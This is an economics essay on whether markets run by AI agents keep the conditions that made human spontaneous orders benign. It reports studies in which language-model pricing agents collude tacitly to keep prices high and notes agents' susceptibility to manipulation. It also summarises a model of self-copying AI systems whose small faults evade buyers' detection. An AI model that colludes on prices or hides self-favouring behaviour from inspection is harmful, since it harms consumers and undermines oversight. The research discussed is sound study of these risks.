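# The conditions that make decentralized order benign, and whether AI agents meet them

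## What makes an order without a designer benign?

A spontaneous order is a stable social pattern that results from many people's actions but that nobody designed or coordinated. Languages, currencies, markets and much of the law grew this way. An essay at Econlib, an online economics library, defines it as "an unintended order of intentional action". The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, and in the twentieth century the economist Friedrich Hayek made it the centre of a theory of law and markets in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. It has always mattered politically because it implies that the lack of a planner need not mean chaos. AI systems have now begun to buy, book and negotiate for people, and whether large numbers of them would settle into a useful order depends on what made the human orders useful.

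In a market, no office decides how much flour reaches a city's bakeries each morning. Farmers plant what they expect to sell, millers buy where grain is cheap, and bakers bake roughly what they sold last week. If one district runs short, prices there rise and somebody finds it worthwhile to bring more. Bread is sold on nearly every street, although no one in the chain aimed at that. Hayek thought such an order could draw on more facts than any one mind could hold, because each person adds what he happens to know. The drawback is that nobody controls the details. He compares it to iron filings around a magnet, where anyone can predict the general shape of the chains but not where a particular filing will end up.

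The common law is the standard legal example of an order without a designer. Two merchants might disagree about a late delivery, which their contract does not cover. The judge asks what each side could reasonably have expected, given how people in that trade usually behave, rather than which result would be best for the country. The judge then states a rule that fits those expectations and decides the case by it. Other merchants plan around the rule, and later judges start from it. Over centuries, these rulings have produced a large body of law that no legislature drafted.

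### Undesigned does not mean good

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can repay any depositor on demand but not all of them at once. If a rumour persuades some depositors that the others are about to withdraw, the safe course for each is to withdraw first. The withdrawals force the bank to sell its loans quickly and at a loss, and a sound bank fails within days because people expected it to. Similarly, a motorway jam can start when one driver brakes a little. Each driver behind brakes slightly harder, until cars half a mile back are standing still with no accident ahead of them. Nobody designed the bank run or the jam, and none of the depositors or drivers broke a rule.

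Hayek conceded that perfectly regular conduct can produce pure disorder. If everyone tried to kill anyone they met, or fled from them, cooperation would be impossible. Most people prefer a larger return to a smaller one, and Hayek thought this was enough to give a society some kind of order. But he thought the order would be beneficial only if people also followed rules about what they ought and ought not to do.

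Hayek did not trust law merely because it had evolved. A judge who overturned a settled rule would defeat the plans that people had built on it, so a bad line of precedent can persist until a legislature changes it for the future. His examples include the law between master and servant and between landlord and tenant, where one side had supplied almost all the judges. Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, had been blunter. Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry, 1982) recounts his view that the common law had often harmed the common good, and that a rule's value comes from its usefulness, whatever its origin. Barry adds that many later classical liberals reject Hayek's parallel between evolved law and the market, because a rule that emerged by accident need not be the rule that a market needs. Their objection has some merit, because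 a judge does not lose money by setting a bad precedent, as a firm does by making a bad product.

Hayek allowed that an order could be spontaneous even if someone had deliberately written every rule it rests on. A stock exchange comes close to this, because nobody sets the prices that result from trading under its written rulebook. So a person can want designed rules for a market without opposing spontaneous order.

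### Three standards of "benign"

Writers on the subject use at least three standards of a good outcome, often without saying which.

When economists call a decentralized order good, they usually mean that it is Pareto efficient, so that no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. This definition is exact enough to prove theorems about, but it is a strange test of whether an order is good for people. An allocation in which one man owns all the food and everyone else is starving can pass, since feeding the others would take something from him. Yet an ordinary prosperous town fails if its residents have missed a single mutually profitable trade.

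An order is benign by the comparative standard if people do better under it than they would under the feasible alternatives. A wasteful market meets this standard if the ministry that would replace it would waste more. Hayek mostly relies on this standard. He grants that the market makes it only probable that people's plans will fit together, but claims that nothing else could integrate so many activities that depend on scattered knowledge. The result of the comparison depends heavily on which alternatives count as feasible, and much of the political disagreement over markets is about that.

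A third standard is whether the order risks ruin, meaning a failure that nobody can repair afterwards. An order may outperform its rivals in every ordinary year and still fail this standard. If it has a 1 per cent chance of permanent collapse each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and a long run of good years would give little warning. Hume and Smith were interested in prosperity, but they often wrote with this standard in mind, asking what keeps a society from collapsing.

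An order is benign if it leaves the people who live under it better off than they would be under the feasible alternatives, and if it corrects its serious errors. This definition doesn't require Pareto efficiency, which is still a useful benchmark because the proofs about it rest on explicit assumptions, and we can check whether those hold.

### The conditions as Hume, Smith and Hayek stated them

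Even sympathetic accounts of spontaneous order attach conditions to its benefits. According to Econlib, the extent to which spontaneous orders are optimal is controversial, and the case for the market depends on enforceable private property, freedom of contract and exchange, the rule of law, and a moral code that gives these legitimacy. Each is a background condition, meaning a feature of the setting without which there is no reason to expect the individual pursuit of gain to produce benign order.

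In *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume gave the shortest list of conditions: people keep what they possess, possessions change hands by consent, and people perform their promises. He wrote that the peace and security of society "entirely depend" on the strict observance of these three rules.

Each of Hume's rules solves a problem. In a passage that Libertarianism.org reprints as *Justice and Property*, he observes that external goods are scarce and that a thief gets the full use of them, whereas someone who injures another's body gains nothing he can use. Possession therefore needs to be stable. But stability alone would leave goods wherever chance had put them, and Hume notes in *Of the transference of property by consent* that people and possessions would then often be badly matched. Transfer by consent lets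 goods move to people who want them more, without renewing disputes over who owns what. Promises let one side of a trade deliver today and the other next month.

Hume insisted that the rules be inflexible, and he used a disputed estate to explain why. One claimant is a rich, foolish bachelor and the judge's enemy, while the other is poor, sensible, the head of a large family and the judge's friend. Someone judging by feeling and circumstance would give the estate to the friend. Hume argued that settling every claim this way would cause "infinite confusion", because each person would bring his own loyalties and grudges. On his account the rules, like the order that grows up under them, are undesigned. They come from self-love, as people's conflicting interests adjust to one another until they form a system that serves the public, although its inventors did not intend that.

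Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a society can survive with very little goodwill. Merchants who feel no affection for one another can still live together by exchanging services at an agreed price, but people who are always ready to injure one another cannot. Even robbers must refrain from robbing each other if they are to have any society at all. Smith therefore called justice "the main pillar" of society and kindness its ornament. It follows that people may use force to make others act justly, but equals have no right to force one another to be kind. Smith also ranked the laws of justice, putting those that protect life and person first, those that protect property second, and those that protect promises last, because losing what one has is worse than not getting what one expected.

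Smith also compared the pursuit of wealth and honours to a race, in which a man may run as hard as he can but may not jostle or throw down his rivals. His later economics kept this limit, allowing everyone to pursue his own interest in his own way as long as he does not violate the laws of justice. Smith did not expect trade alone to administer those laws or maintain the public works that no private person could run at a profit, so he assigned both tasks to the government.

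Hayek's version is the most general. His thesis, which Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* quotes, is that people do best when all may use their own knowledge for their own purposes, limited only by rules of just conduct that apply to everyone. In Hayek's account, such rules serve no particular aim of a ruler and cover an unknown number of future cases. They are mainly prohibitions that define a protected domain for each person, a range of things that he may control and others may not interfere with. Someone who knows these boundaries can make plans with a fair chance of success.

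The rules do not protect every expectation. A new shop may ruin an old one, and customers may leave a supplier who was counting on them. Hayek thought these disappointments essential. If the law obliged everyone to keep doing what others had come to expect, then as soon as circumstances changed, some people would be unable to comply, which would upset others' plans and cause further failures. He also held that some rules need enforcement, because each person would gain by ignoring them, but the order depends on people generally obeying them.

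Hume and Smith argue well from ordinary observation and imagined cases, but they don't test their claims. Hayek goes further, calling civilisation's dependence on protected domains as well demonstrated as any truth in the field. He supports this with anthropological evidence that property is very old, which doesn't show that private ownership is the only arrangement that would work. Econlib itself cites the Nobel laureate Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that share pastures, forests and fishing waters without destroying them, under systems that the state did not impose. The condition that remains is that people need settled rules about who may use what, and individual ownership is one way to have them.

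The boundaries also sometimes need to be redrawn. Hayek says exclusive ownership works well for movable objects because their use mostly affects the owner. It works less well for land because of what he calls neighbourhood effects and economists call externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. Radio waves cannot be fenced off, and he accepted that they might require new ideas of control.

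### What each condition does

Later sociology and economics add to these lists. The conditions are easier to compare by the work they do in keeping an order benign.

| Function | Condition | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Secure property | Marks what each person may use and must leave alone |
| | Enforcement | Makes theft, fraud and breach of contract cost more than they yield |
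| | Trust | Allows honest dealing where no court could check |
| Correcting error | Informative prices | Show where people want more of something, and where less |
| | Profit and loss | Enlarge firms that serve their customers and shrink those that do not |
| | Exit | Allows people to leave a supplier, platform, employer or jurisdiction |
| | Slow change of rules | Leaves time to see what a rule does before others build on it |
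| Limiting damage | Varied judgment | Makes it unlikely that everyone makes the same mistake at once |
| | Loose coupling | Keeps a failure in one place from quickly causing failures elsewhere |

Hume and Smith wrote mainly about preventing harm, while Hayek wrote much more than they did about correction. None of them listed varied judgment or loose coupling as a condition in the statements above, perhaps because they could take both for granted among people who knew different things and lived some distance apart.

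The bank run shows that secure property and valid contracts are not enough to make a decentralized order benign. Each depositor was enforcing a valid contract, but they all decided to withdraw in the same week, and every withdrawal weakened the claims of those who had not yet withdrawn. Profit and loss work over months, too slowly to stop a run that took days.

Some of the conditions also conflict. Slow change gives people a chance to notice a bad rule, but it keeps the rule in force longer. Hayek warned that judge-made law might adapt too slowly to wholly new circumstances.

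### AI agents, and three features that matter

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying, messaging or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents that act for different principals and trade, compete or communicate with one another.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, describes how a market of AI agents might work. In its hypothetical example, two people want the same holiday lodging on the same date, and each has an assistant that has information about the user's tastes and other pending requests. The assistants bid through a third agent. One gives way and receives a payment in a virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. The paper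 points to existing technical standards for connecting agents, including Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol. It argues that, on the present course, a large agent economy will emerge without anyone having planned it, closely tied to the human one. This is a forecast by researchers who want such markets designed in advance. Still, the economy they predict would be a spontaneous order in the full sense, and they do not assume that it will be benign.

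Three features of agents put the background conditions in doubt: speed, similarity and delegation.

Speed most directly affects how errors are corrected. Tomašev and colleagues note that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time and safeguards have to be in place beforehand. At that speed, prices may still move and losing firms may still close, but a person needs hours or days to notice a problem and decide to leave.

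AI agents may lack varied judgment because many of them share a model. Training a leading model is expensive and few companies do it, so agents that serve thousands of unconnected principals may run on the same one. Current agents are known to invent facts, flatter users and be vulnerable to adversarial manipulation. A swindler who finds a gullible human buyer has one victim, but a trick that exploits a weakness in a widely used model may work on every agent built on it.

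Delegation raises questions about property, enforcement and trust, and about what prices mean. In Hume's account, the person who obeys the rules also owns the goods and suffers if he breaks his word. With an agent, these roles are split among different parties. The user wants the lodging, the agent makes the bid, and a company trained the model, so it may be unclear who ought to pay when the agent commits to something the user never wanted. The outcome also depends on the agent's skill as well as the user's wishes. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so two users who want the same thing equally may pay different prices for it.

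## When is a competitive market efficient, and which assumptions do AI agents break?

Two theorems in economics come close to proving that an order without a designer can be good. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave them their modern form in the early 1950s. Both concern competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which each person has the bundle of goods he likes best among those he can afford, each firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply equals demand for every good. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if certain assumptions hold. The second is that a market can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. So a person who finds the market's outcome unfair could, in principle, change who owns what at the start and leave the rest to trade.

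The proof of the first theorem is short. Consider an economy in equilibrium where people trade things they already own, and suppose that some other allocation would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded their new bundle at the market prices, since otherwise they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and spent the change on something they liked even more. The new bundles together therefore cost more than everything people own, or Σ p·x′ > Σ p·ω, where p is the prices, x′ the new bundles and ω the endowments. But people can only share out what they own, so Σ x′ cannot exceed Σ ω, and the better allocation is impossible. The argument is the same in an economy with production, except that it also relies on profit maximisation, which ensures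 that no feasible production plan is worth more at the market prices than the one firms chose.

| Assumption | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete markets | Everything people care about has a price, including future delivery and insurance | People would pay for things that nobody can sell them |
| Price-taking | No buyer or seller can move the price | A seller holds goods back to make them dearer |
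| No externalities | A trade affects only the people who make it | The price leaves out harm to others |
| Local nonsatiation | Some small change to any bundle would always please its owner | Someone sits on wealth that is useless to him and useful to others |
| Convexity (second theorem only) | People like mixtures at least as well as extremes, and large-scale production is no cheaper per unit | No set of prices may support the efficient allocation |

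### What an externality costs

Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a good at price p, firms supply p units, and each unit does 20 worth of damage to neighbours who neither buy nor sell it. Demand equals supply at a price of 50, so the market trades 50 units. The qth unit is worth 100 − q to its buyer and costs q to make, or q + 20 counting the damage, so only the first 40 units are worth making. The net loss per unit rises steadily from zero at the 40th unit to 20 at the 50th, so the ten extra units cause a total loss of ½ × 10 × 20 = 100.

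A tax of 20 per unit would fix this by adding the omitted cost to the price. Buyers would pay 60, firms would keep 40, and the market would trade 40 units without anyone telling individual firms what to make.

Now suppose one company owns all the firms and there is no tax. It would restrict output to about 33 units and charge about 67. This is the usual complaint against monopoly, but here the loss compared with the best outcome is only about 44. Breaking up the company would satisfy one more of the theorem's assumptions and raise the loss to 100. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved what economists call the theory of the second best, which says that when a market cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the others may make things worse. So we can't judge a market by counting how many assumptions it satisfies, and AI agents could make a market more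 competitive without making it better.

### What the theorems leave out

Arrow and Debreu proved in 1954 that equilibrium prices exist under suitable conditions, but not that a market would reach them. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods and three consumers, each of whom owns one good and wants to use it in fixed proportions with another. If the price of each good rises when people want more of it than there is and falls when they want less, prices circle the equilibrium forever. The first welfare theorem applies only to markets in equilibrium, so it does not show that Scarf's market is efficient.

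Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that markets with imperfect information are generally inefficient, even by a standard that allows for the missing information. For example, a person with full house insurance takes slightly less care with fire, which raises everybody's premium by a small amount that nobody charges him for. A subsidy on smoke alarms might leave all the policyholders better off, even if the government didn't know who was careless. The result removes the presumption that a market with free trade and no obvious pollution must be efficient, though it doesn't imply that a real government would pick the right subsidy.

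### Cheaper search and cheaper contracts

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market, such as the cost of finding prices, negotiating terms and writing contracts, explain much about how people organise an economy. AI agents could do most of this work very cheaply. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if they did.

Some likely effects of AI agents would bring markets closer to the conditions the theorems assume. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once, and it can haggle for months because the only expense is computing power. Many people choose phone contracts that suit their usage badly, and phone companies profit from this. An agent that knew a customer's usage could choose better. Agents could also help to fill in missing markets. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that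 lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page they read, so the small cost that these visits have always imposed on owners can now have a price. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, agree that lower frictions push markets towards the Arrow-Debreu model, although agents that misread what their principals want could push them away from it.

One reason for caution is that the internet largely failed to make prices for the same thing converge, as Shahidi and colleagues note. Many economists had expected it to, because it made prices so easy to compare. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices. If an agent finds the one hotel that suits its user perfectly, that hotel faces less competition for him than it did when he would have settled for any of five. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare as buyers' agents get better at comparing them.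 Some frictions were useful too. The effort of writing a job application limited how many employers received, and once agents can write tailored ones with almost no effort, employers may get too many to read. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. That seems right, and the theory of the second best gives a general reason for it.

The companies that supply the agents also fit the theorems' assumptions poorly. Suppose a model costs a billion dollars to train and one cent to run. In an efficient market, anyone who values a run at more than a cent would get one, but at a price of one cent the company never recovers its billion. Costs like these violate the convexity assumption. They also tend to leave a market with few suppliers, and suppliers in such a market are rarely price-takers.

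### Pricing agents that do not undercut each other

Economists have tested the price-taking assumption in experiments more than any other. They usually use a model called Bertrand competition, where each firm posts a price and customers favour the cheaper one. If the firms compete only once, each gains by undercutting the other until prices are low. If they compete repeatedly, a high price can last as long as each firm expects a cut to start a price war. Many outcomes are theoretically possible under repeated competition, and the theory does not predict which one a given pair of firms will reach.

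In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the study that started most of the current debate. They had two simple learning programs set prices in a repeated Bertrand market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run payoff of each action in each situation, tries different actions, and updates the table after every result. With enough time, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They responded to a price cut with low prices of their own, then gradually raised them again over several periods. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Researchers call the outcome algorithmic collusion, although it involves no agreement and may break no law.

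Sceptics replied that no business would use these programs, because they need long and costly training and a rival could easily exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested agents without those drawbacks. They gave each of two firms a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and told it in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Each model could see all past prices and its own sales. The researchers did not hint at collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

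Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt repeated that long-run profit was the goal, profits came close to those of a monopoly. When it instead mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold with the newer GPT-5.2 model, random noise, unequal demand and different kinds of pricing agent in the same market.

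Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where collusion should be harder. The goods are identical, so the cheaper firm takes every customer. They first ran seven conventional learning algorithms against one another and against copies of themselves for ten million periods. One of them, UCB, favours prices it has rarely tried. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended in the competitive region, as did five of the seven pairings with it.

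Language models then produced both extremes, depending on how the researchers connected them to the market. Some agents read the raw history of both firms' prices and posted one price each period. When two of these agents competed, they kept prices high. Other agents read a summary of their own results every 25 periods and produced a set of probabilities, from which the software drew the next 25 prices. When two of these competed, prices drifted down towards cost. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other learned to price just below it and take the customers, and neither lowered its price to cost. Such a market may keep cycling, rather like Scarf's. Bichler and colleagues point out that a regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss how the agent was connected to the market, which made the difference here.

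Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, usually with two firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews the field studies, the most telling of which covers German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software only helped stations judge their customers better, a single adopter should have gained too. The same review notes that, in theory and in laboratory experiments, collusion among people gets harder as the number of firms grows. Differences between agents may also make collusion harder. In the model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent that puts less weight on future profits has more to gain from undercutting, so unequal patience makes high prices harder to sustain. A market in which most sellers used the same model with similar instructions would lack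 some of that protection.

Financial markets raise a further problem because their prices are supposed to carry information. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several speculators receive private news about an asset's value. Competing speculators trade aggressively on this news, which reduces one another's profits and moves the price towards the true value. A cartel would trade less aggressively and earn more. When Q-learning programs replaced the speculators, they often earned more than competing speculators would. This harmed others in the market by lowering liquidity and making prices less informative.

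Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes later simulations with programs that can plan ahead. After good news, these programs bought together and pushed the price above its true value, then sold until it fell back to that value, profiting at the expense of traders who follow trends. Goldstein thinks such experiments carry over to real markets unusually well because programs, unlike human subjects, behave the same way inside and outside the laboratory. But the results may still not carry over, because a real exchange has more traders, more kinds of software, and people who change their methods when they lose money.

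### Strategy or poor exploration?

Researchers disagree about why learning programs end up with high prices. One explanation is that each program avoids undercutting the others because it has learned that they retaliate. Another is that the programs explore too little. A program that tried a low price a few times and happened to do badly may never try it again. Hadfield and Koh summarise 2023 work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suspect insufficient exploration and report that forcing the programs to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level.

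Dou and colleagues found both mechanisms in the same market. When random trading was light, the programs traded gently and punished any rival whose trades moved the price past a threshold, which Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence". When random trading was heavy, the programs could not have detected a cheat, but they still avoided aggressive trading because of a few unlucky losses, which he calls "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, the collusion disappeared.

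Some of Bichler and colleagues' results fit the second account. Two UCB programs kept prices near the ceiling, although each learned only from its own profits and did not forecast its rival's response. When algorithms that calculated what every other price would have earned faced each other, they settled in the competitive region within 10,000 periods. Pairs of programs without this information typically needed about 600,000.

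If high prices come from bad learning, as one account holds, better software should lower them, and a regulator could require sellers to use algorithms that explore properly. But if they come from strategy, as the other holds, better software may make them more stable.

For language models, the evidence leans towards strategy as the explanation for high prices. The models start with general knowledge and reach high prices quickly, so an unlucky run of early trials explains less. Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affects prices. They rewound a simulation, replaced the reasoning with a passage from another run that advised avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. Prices were substantially higher as a result. Fish and colleagues leave open why training leads models to write such text. Bichler and colleagues could eliminate the high prices by changing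 how an agent reads and reports, so collusion looks more like a common hazard of pricing agents than a fixed trait.

### Machines that copy themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model a market that is inefficient even though everyone takes prices as given. Each firm runs one machine, and people decide only how much electricity it gets. The machine's software sets how its output is divided. The first h units become copies of the machine, with the same software, and the rest become consumer goods. The efficient machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself once and turns everything left over into consumer goods.

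Imagine a machine that produces three units, some of them copies of itself and the rest consumer goods. The efficient version makes one copy and two goods. A software error creates a version that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 goods. If buyers cannot tell the versions apart, their copies sell at the same price. If that price also equals the price of a consumer good, the firm with the faulty machine earns as much as any other and has no reason to switch it off. The faulty line grows by 10 per cent each generation, while the efficient machines only replace themselves. One faulty machine in a million becomes about 117 in a million after 50 generations.

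If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop this by pricing machines with h above 1 at zero. Firms then gain nothing by making those machines and give them less electricity. If buyers cannot read the software at all, the efficient equilibrium still exists, but any self-promoting variant can invade it. In the only stable equilibrium, machines then make only machines and people consume nothing.

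Ely and Szentes then allow buyers a noisy reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced. They prove that the same bleak equilibrium is the only stable one, however precise the reading is, because very small faults are almost undetectable. Suppose a reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of an error falls linearly to zero at those limits. A machine that makes 1.001 copies gains 0.1 per cent a generation. Buyers can detect this only when the error is within 0.001 of the maximum, which happens about five times in 100,000. Even if they destroyed every machine they caught, the line would still grow by about 0.095 per cent a generation. Halving the fault halves the advantage but quarters the risk of detection, so a small enough fault can always spread.

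Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The theorem assumes complete markets, but here goods that differ in a way that matters have to trade at a single price. The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold in reality. The proof requires errors to become rare near their limits. If all errors within a narrow range were equally likely, buyers would catch small faults often enough that the proof would fail. Buyers in the model also judge a machine by one reading and can respond to a fault only through prices, whereas a real manufacturer could test thousands of units and average the results, or rewrite the software. The paper is therefore weak as a forecast of zero consumption, but it gives a good reason to inspect AI systems that help to build other AI systems, even in a highly competitive market.

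### Whose welfare counts

Whether an outcome is Pareto efficient depends on whose welfare counts. Economists have rarely needed to specify this, because they counted only people, not tools. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that advanced AI would make this a real choice, and restates the first welfare theorem with an explicit rule that sorts AI systems into four kinds. Tools and delegates, which act for a principal, have no welfare in the calculation. The other two kinds do, one because they run their own economic affairs and the other because they may be conscious. Perrier doesn't claim that any present system belongs to either of these last two kinds.

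Whether an allocation is efficient depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose a company could run its AI systems on either of two schedules at the same cost, and the systems would be better off on the one it doesn't use. The current schedule is inefficient if the systems' welfare counts as well as people's, because switching would help the systems without making anyone worse off. If only people count, switching would improve nothing. Counting the systems can also have the opposite effect, since a change that helps people at the systems' expense is then no longer a Pareto improvement.

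With the rule fixed in advance, Perrier recovers the usual proof under further conditions. An agent must serve its principal's welfare, or the price of using it must correct for the difference. Nobody may manipulate another's beliefs or tastes without compensation or regulation, and buyers must be able to verify what they are buying. If sellers can fake certificates of authenticity well enough, genuine and fraudulent goods will sell at the same price, much as good and faulty machines do in Ely and Szentes's model.

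Perrier accepts that economists already know most of these failures under older names. No actual economy would meet all the conditions, so the theorem is more useful for locating a problem than for showing that a market is efficient. But no improvement in prices or contracts can supply the rule about whose welfare counts. In a companion paper on the second theorem, Perrier adds that moral status and preferences must also stay stable. A government that redistributes wealth to reach a chosen allocation needs a settled ranking of outcomes, and it would lack one if the AI systems whose welfare it counts could rewrite their preferences after the transfer.

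## Do prices still reflect what people want when agents choose for them?

The welfare theorems assume that whoever makes a purchase knows what the consumer wants. Hayek relied on the same assumption in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, his 1945 essay on prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. The higher price guides them well only if the people bidding it up have a more valuable use for the metal.

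For prices to reflect what people want, buyers also have to notice their mistakes. Someone who buys a dull novel on a friend's advice finds out by reading it and ignores the friend's advice next time. An AI agent buying for someone may misread what that person wants, and the person may not see enough of the decision to correct the mistake.

### When mistakes cancel out

An agent that misjudges what its principal wants can buy him the wrong goods. Such mistakes can also stop prices from reflecting what buyers want. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices stay informative if each buyer is too small to affect them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Prices may stop being informative if agents systematically favour certain marketplaces, or if a third party manipulates their choices.

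Without the damage to neighbours, 50 units trade at a price of 50 in the earlier market, and buyers and sellers together gain 2,500. Suppose there are a hundred buyers who each want one unit, and their values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every buyer's agent overstates this value by 10, demand rises from 100 − p to 110 − p while firms still supply p units, so price and quantity both rise to 55. The last unit costs 55 to make but goes to someone who values it at 45. The loss on the five extra units is ½ × 5 × 10 = 25, or 1 per cent of the possible gain.

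The loss is small because a modest bias changes only the purchases that were close to break-even. The loss grows with the square of the bias, so agents that overstated values by 40 would waste 400, or 16 per cent. A lasting bias would do more damage, because firms would build factories to meet demand that doesn't exist. Even the small bias costs buyers far more than 25. They pay 5 more for every unit, and their share of the gain falls from 1,250 to about 960, while the sellers' share rises from 1,250 to about 1,510. Sellers therefore have good reason to encourage the bias.

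If each agent is instead equally likely to overstate or understate its buyer's value by 10, the price stays at the correct level of about 50. But about five buyers who value the good at more than 50 go without it, and about five who value it at less than 50 get it. The loss is about 50, twice as much as with the shared bias.

Agents' mistakes can help buyers as a group. If all the agents understated values by 10, the price would fall to 45 and the buyers' total gain would rise to about 1,460, at the sellers' expense. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which consumers are also better off because the mistakes lower prices.

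Real agents' mistakes don't seem to average out to zero. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) lists recent studies that find systematic biases in agents' purchases, and these biases differ from model to model. A group at the MIT Media Lab built ABxLab to test for such biases. The tool sits between a website and an agent, changes a price or rating or adds a nudge, and records what the agent does. A seller could run similar trials to find wording that makes a popular agent buy, and using that wording would push many agents' mistakes in the same direction.

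### Wants that people discover by buying

Better software would not entirely remove the gap between wants and purchases, because people often learn what they want by seeing what they get. *Markets, agency, and trust* (2026), by Brennan McDavid, Lynne Kiesling and David Chassin, argues that AI agents move Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge (the "knowledge problem") into the relationship between people and their agents, without solving it. Kiesling explains on her blog, Knowledge Problem, that a person puts some of their knowledge into the agent's settings and the model infers some more. The rest surfaces only when the person sees an outcome and objects that it isn't what they meant.

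Their case study is household electricity. They describe TESS, a platform for simulating and prototyping local power markets in which thermostats, water heaters, batteries and car chargers bid according to their owners' preferences. The market sets a price at which supply equals demand, and the devices adjust to it. A household might set its water heater to wait whenever power is expensive, and its car charger to pay almost anything in the hours before someone leaves for work. When power is scarce, the devices that switch off are the ones whose owners care least about running them at that time.

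The price in such a market reflects what people want only as well as the settings do. If thousands of families never change the manufacturer's default, the price will largely reflect the manufacturer's guess about what they want. The case study shows how to design a market around delegation, but not how closely the bids match what households would have chosen. Kiesling concludes that the way people state, check and override their instructions is part of the market's design. That seems right, since a family can't correct a setting it doesn't understand.

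### The same goal, different instructions

People who want the same thing may also get different results because they instruct their agents differently. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so an agreement created $4,000 for them to divide. Participants earned a larger bonus if their agents won a larger share, so they all had the same aim, and differences in taste should not have affected the results.

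Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. The participants' measured characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical representation of the instructions' wording explained 63 per cent, and using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. The price of a car may also depend partly on how well each side writes its instructions. One benefit is that agents built on the same model need not all behave alike if their principals instruct them differently.

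Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found almost the opposite in a market with real goods. The company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, after allowing for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. But on average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

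The two experiments may have had different results because they asked people to do different things. Imas and colleagues had participants write and practise a full strategy, whereas Anthropic's participants gave their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. Anthropic also compared its best model at the time with its smallest. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* also describes a gap between agents in simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more.

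The people with the weaker model in *Project Deal* generally didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by the stronger and weaker models scored 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The participants were colleagues trading small items at a company that makes the agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. But such losses are generally hard to see, because a buyer can't tell that he paid $2.45 too much unless he knows what another agent would have paid. By contrast, when one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, the duplication was obvious as soon as he saw it.

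### Matches with many traits

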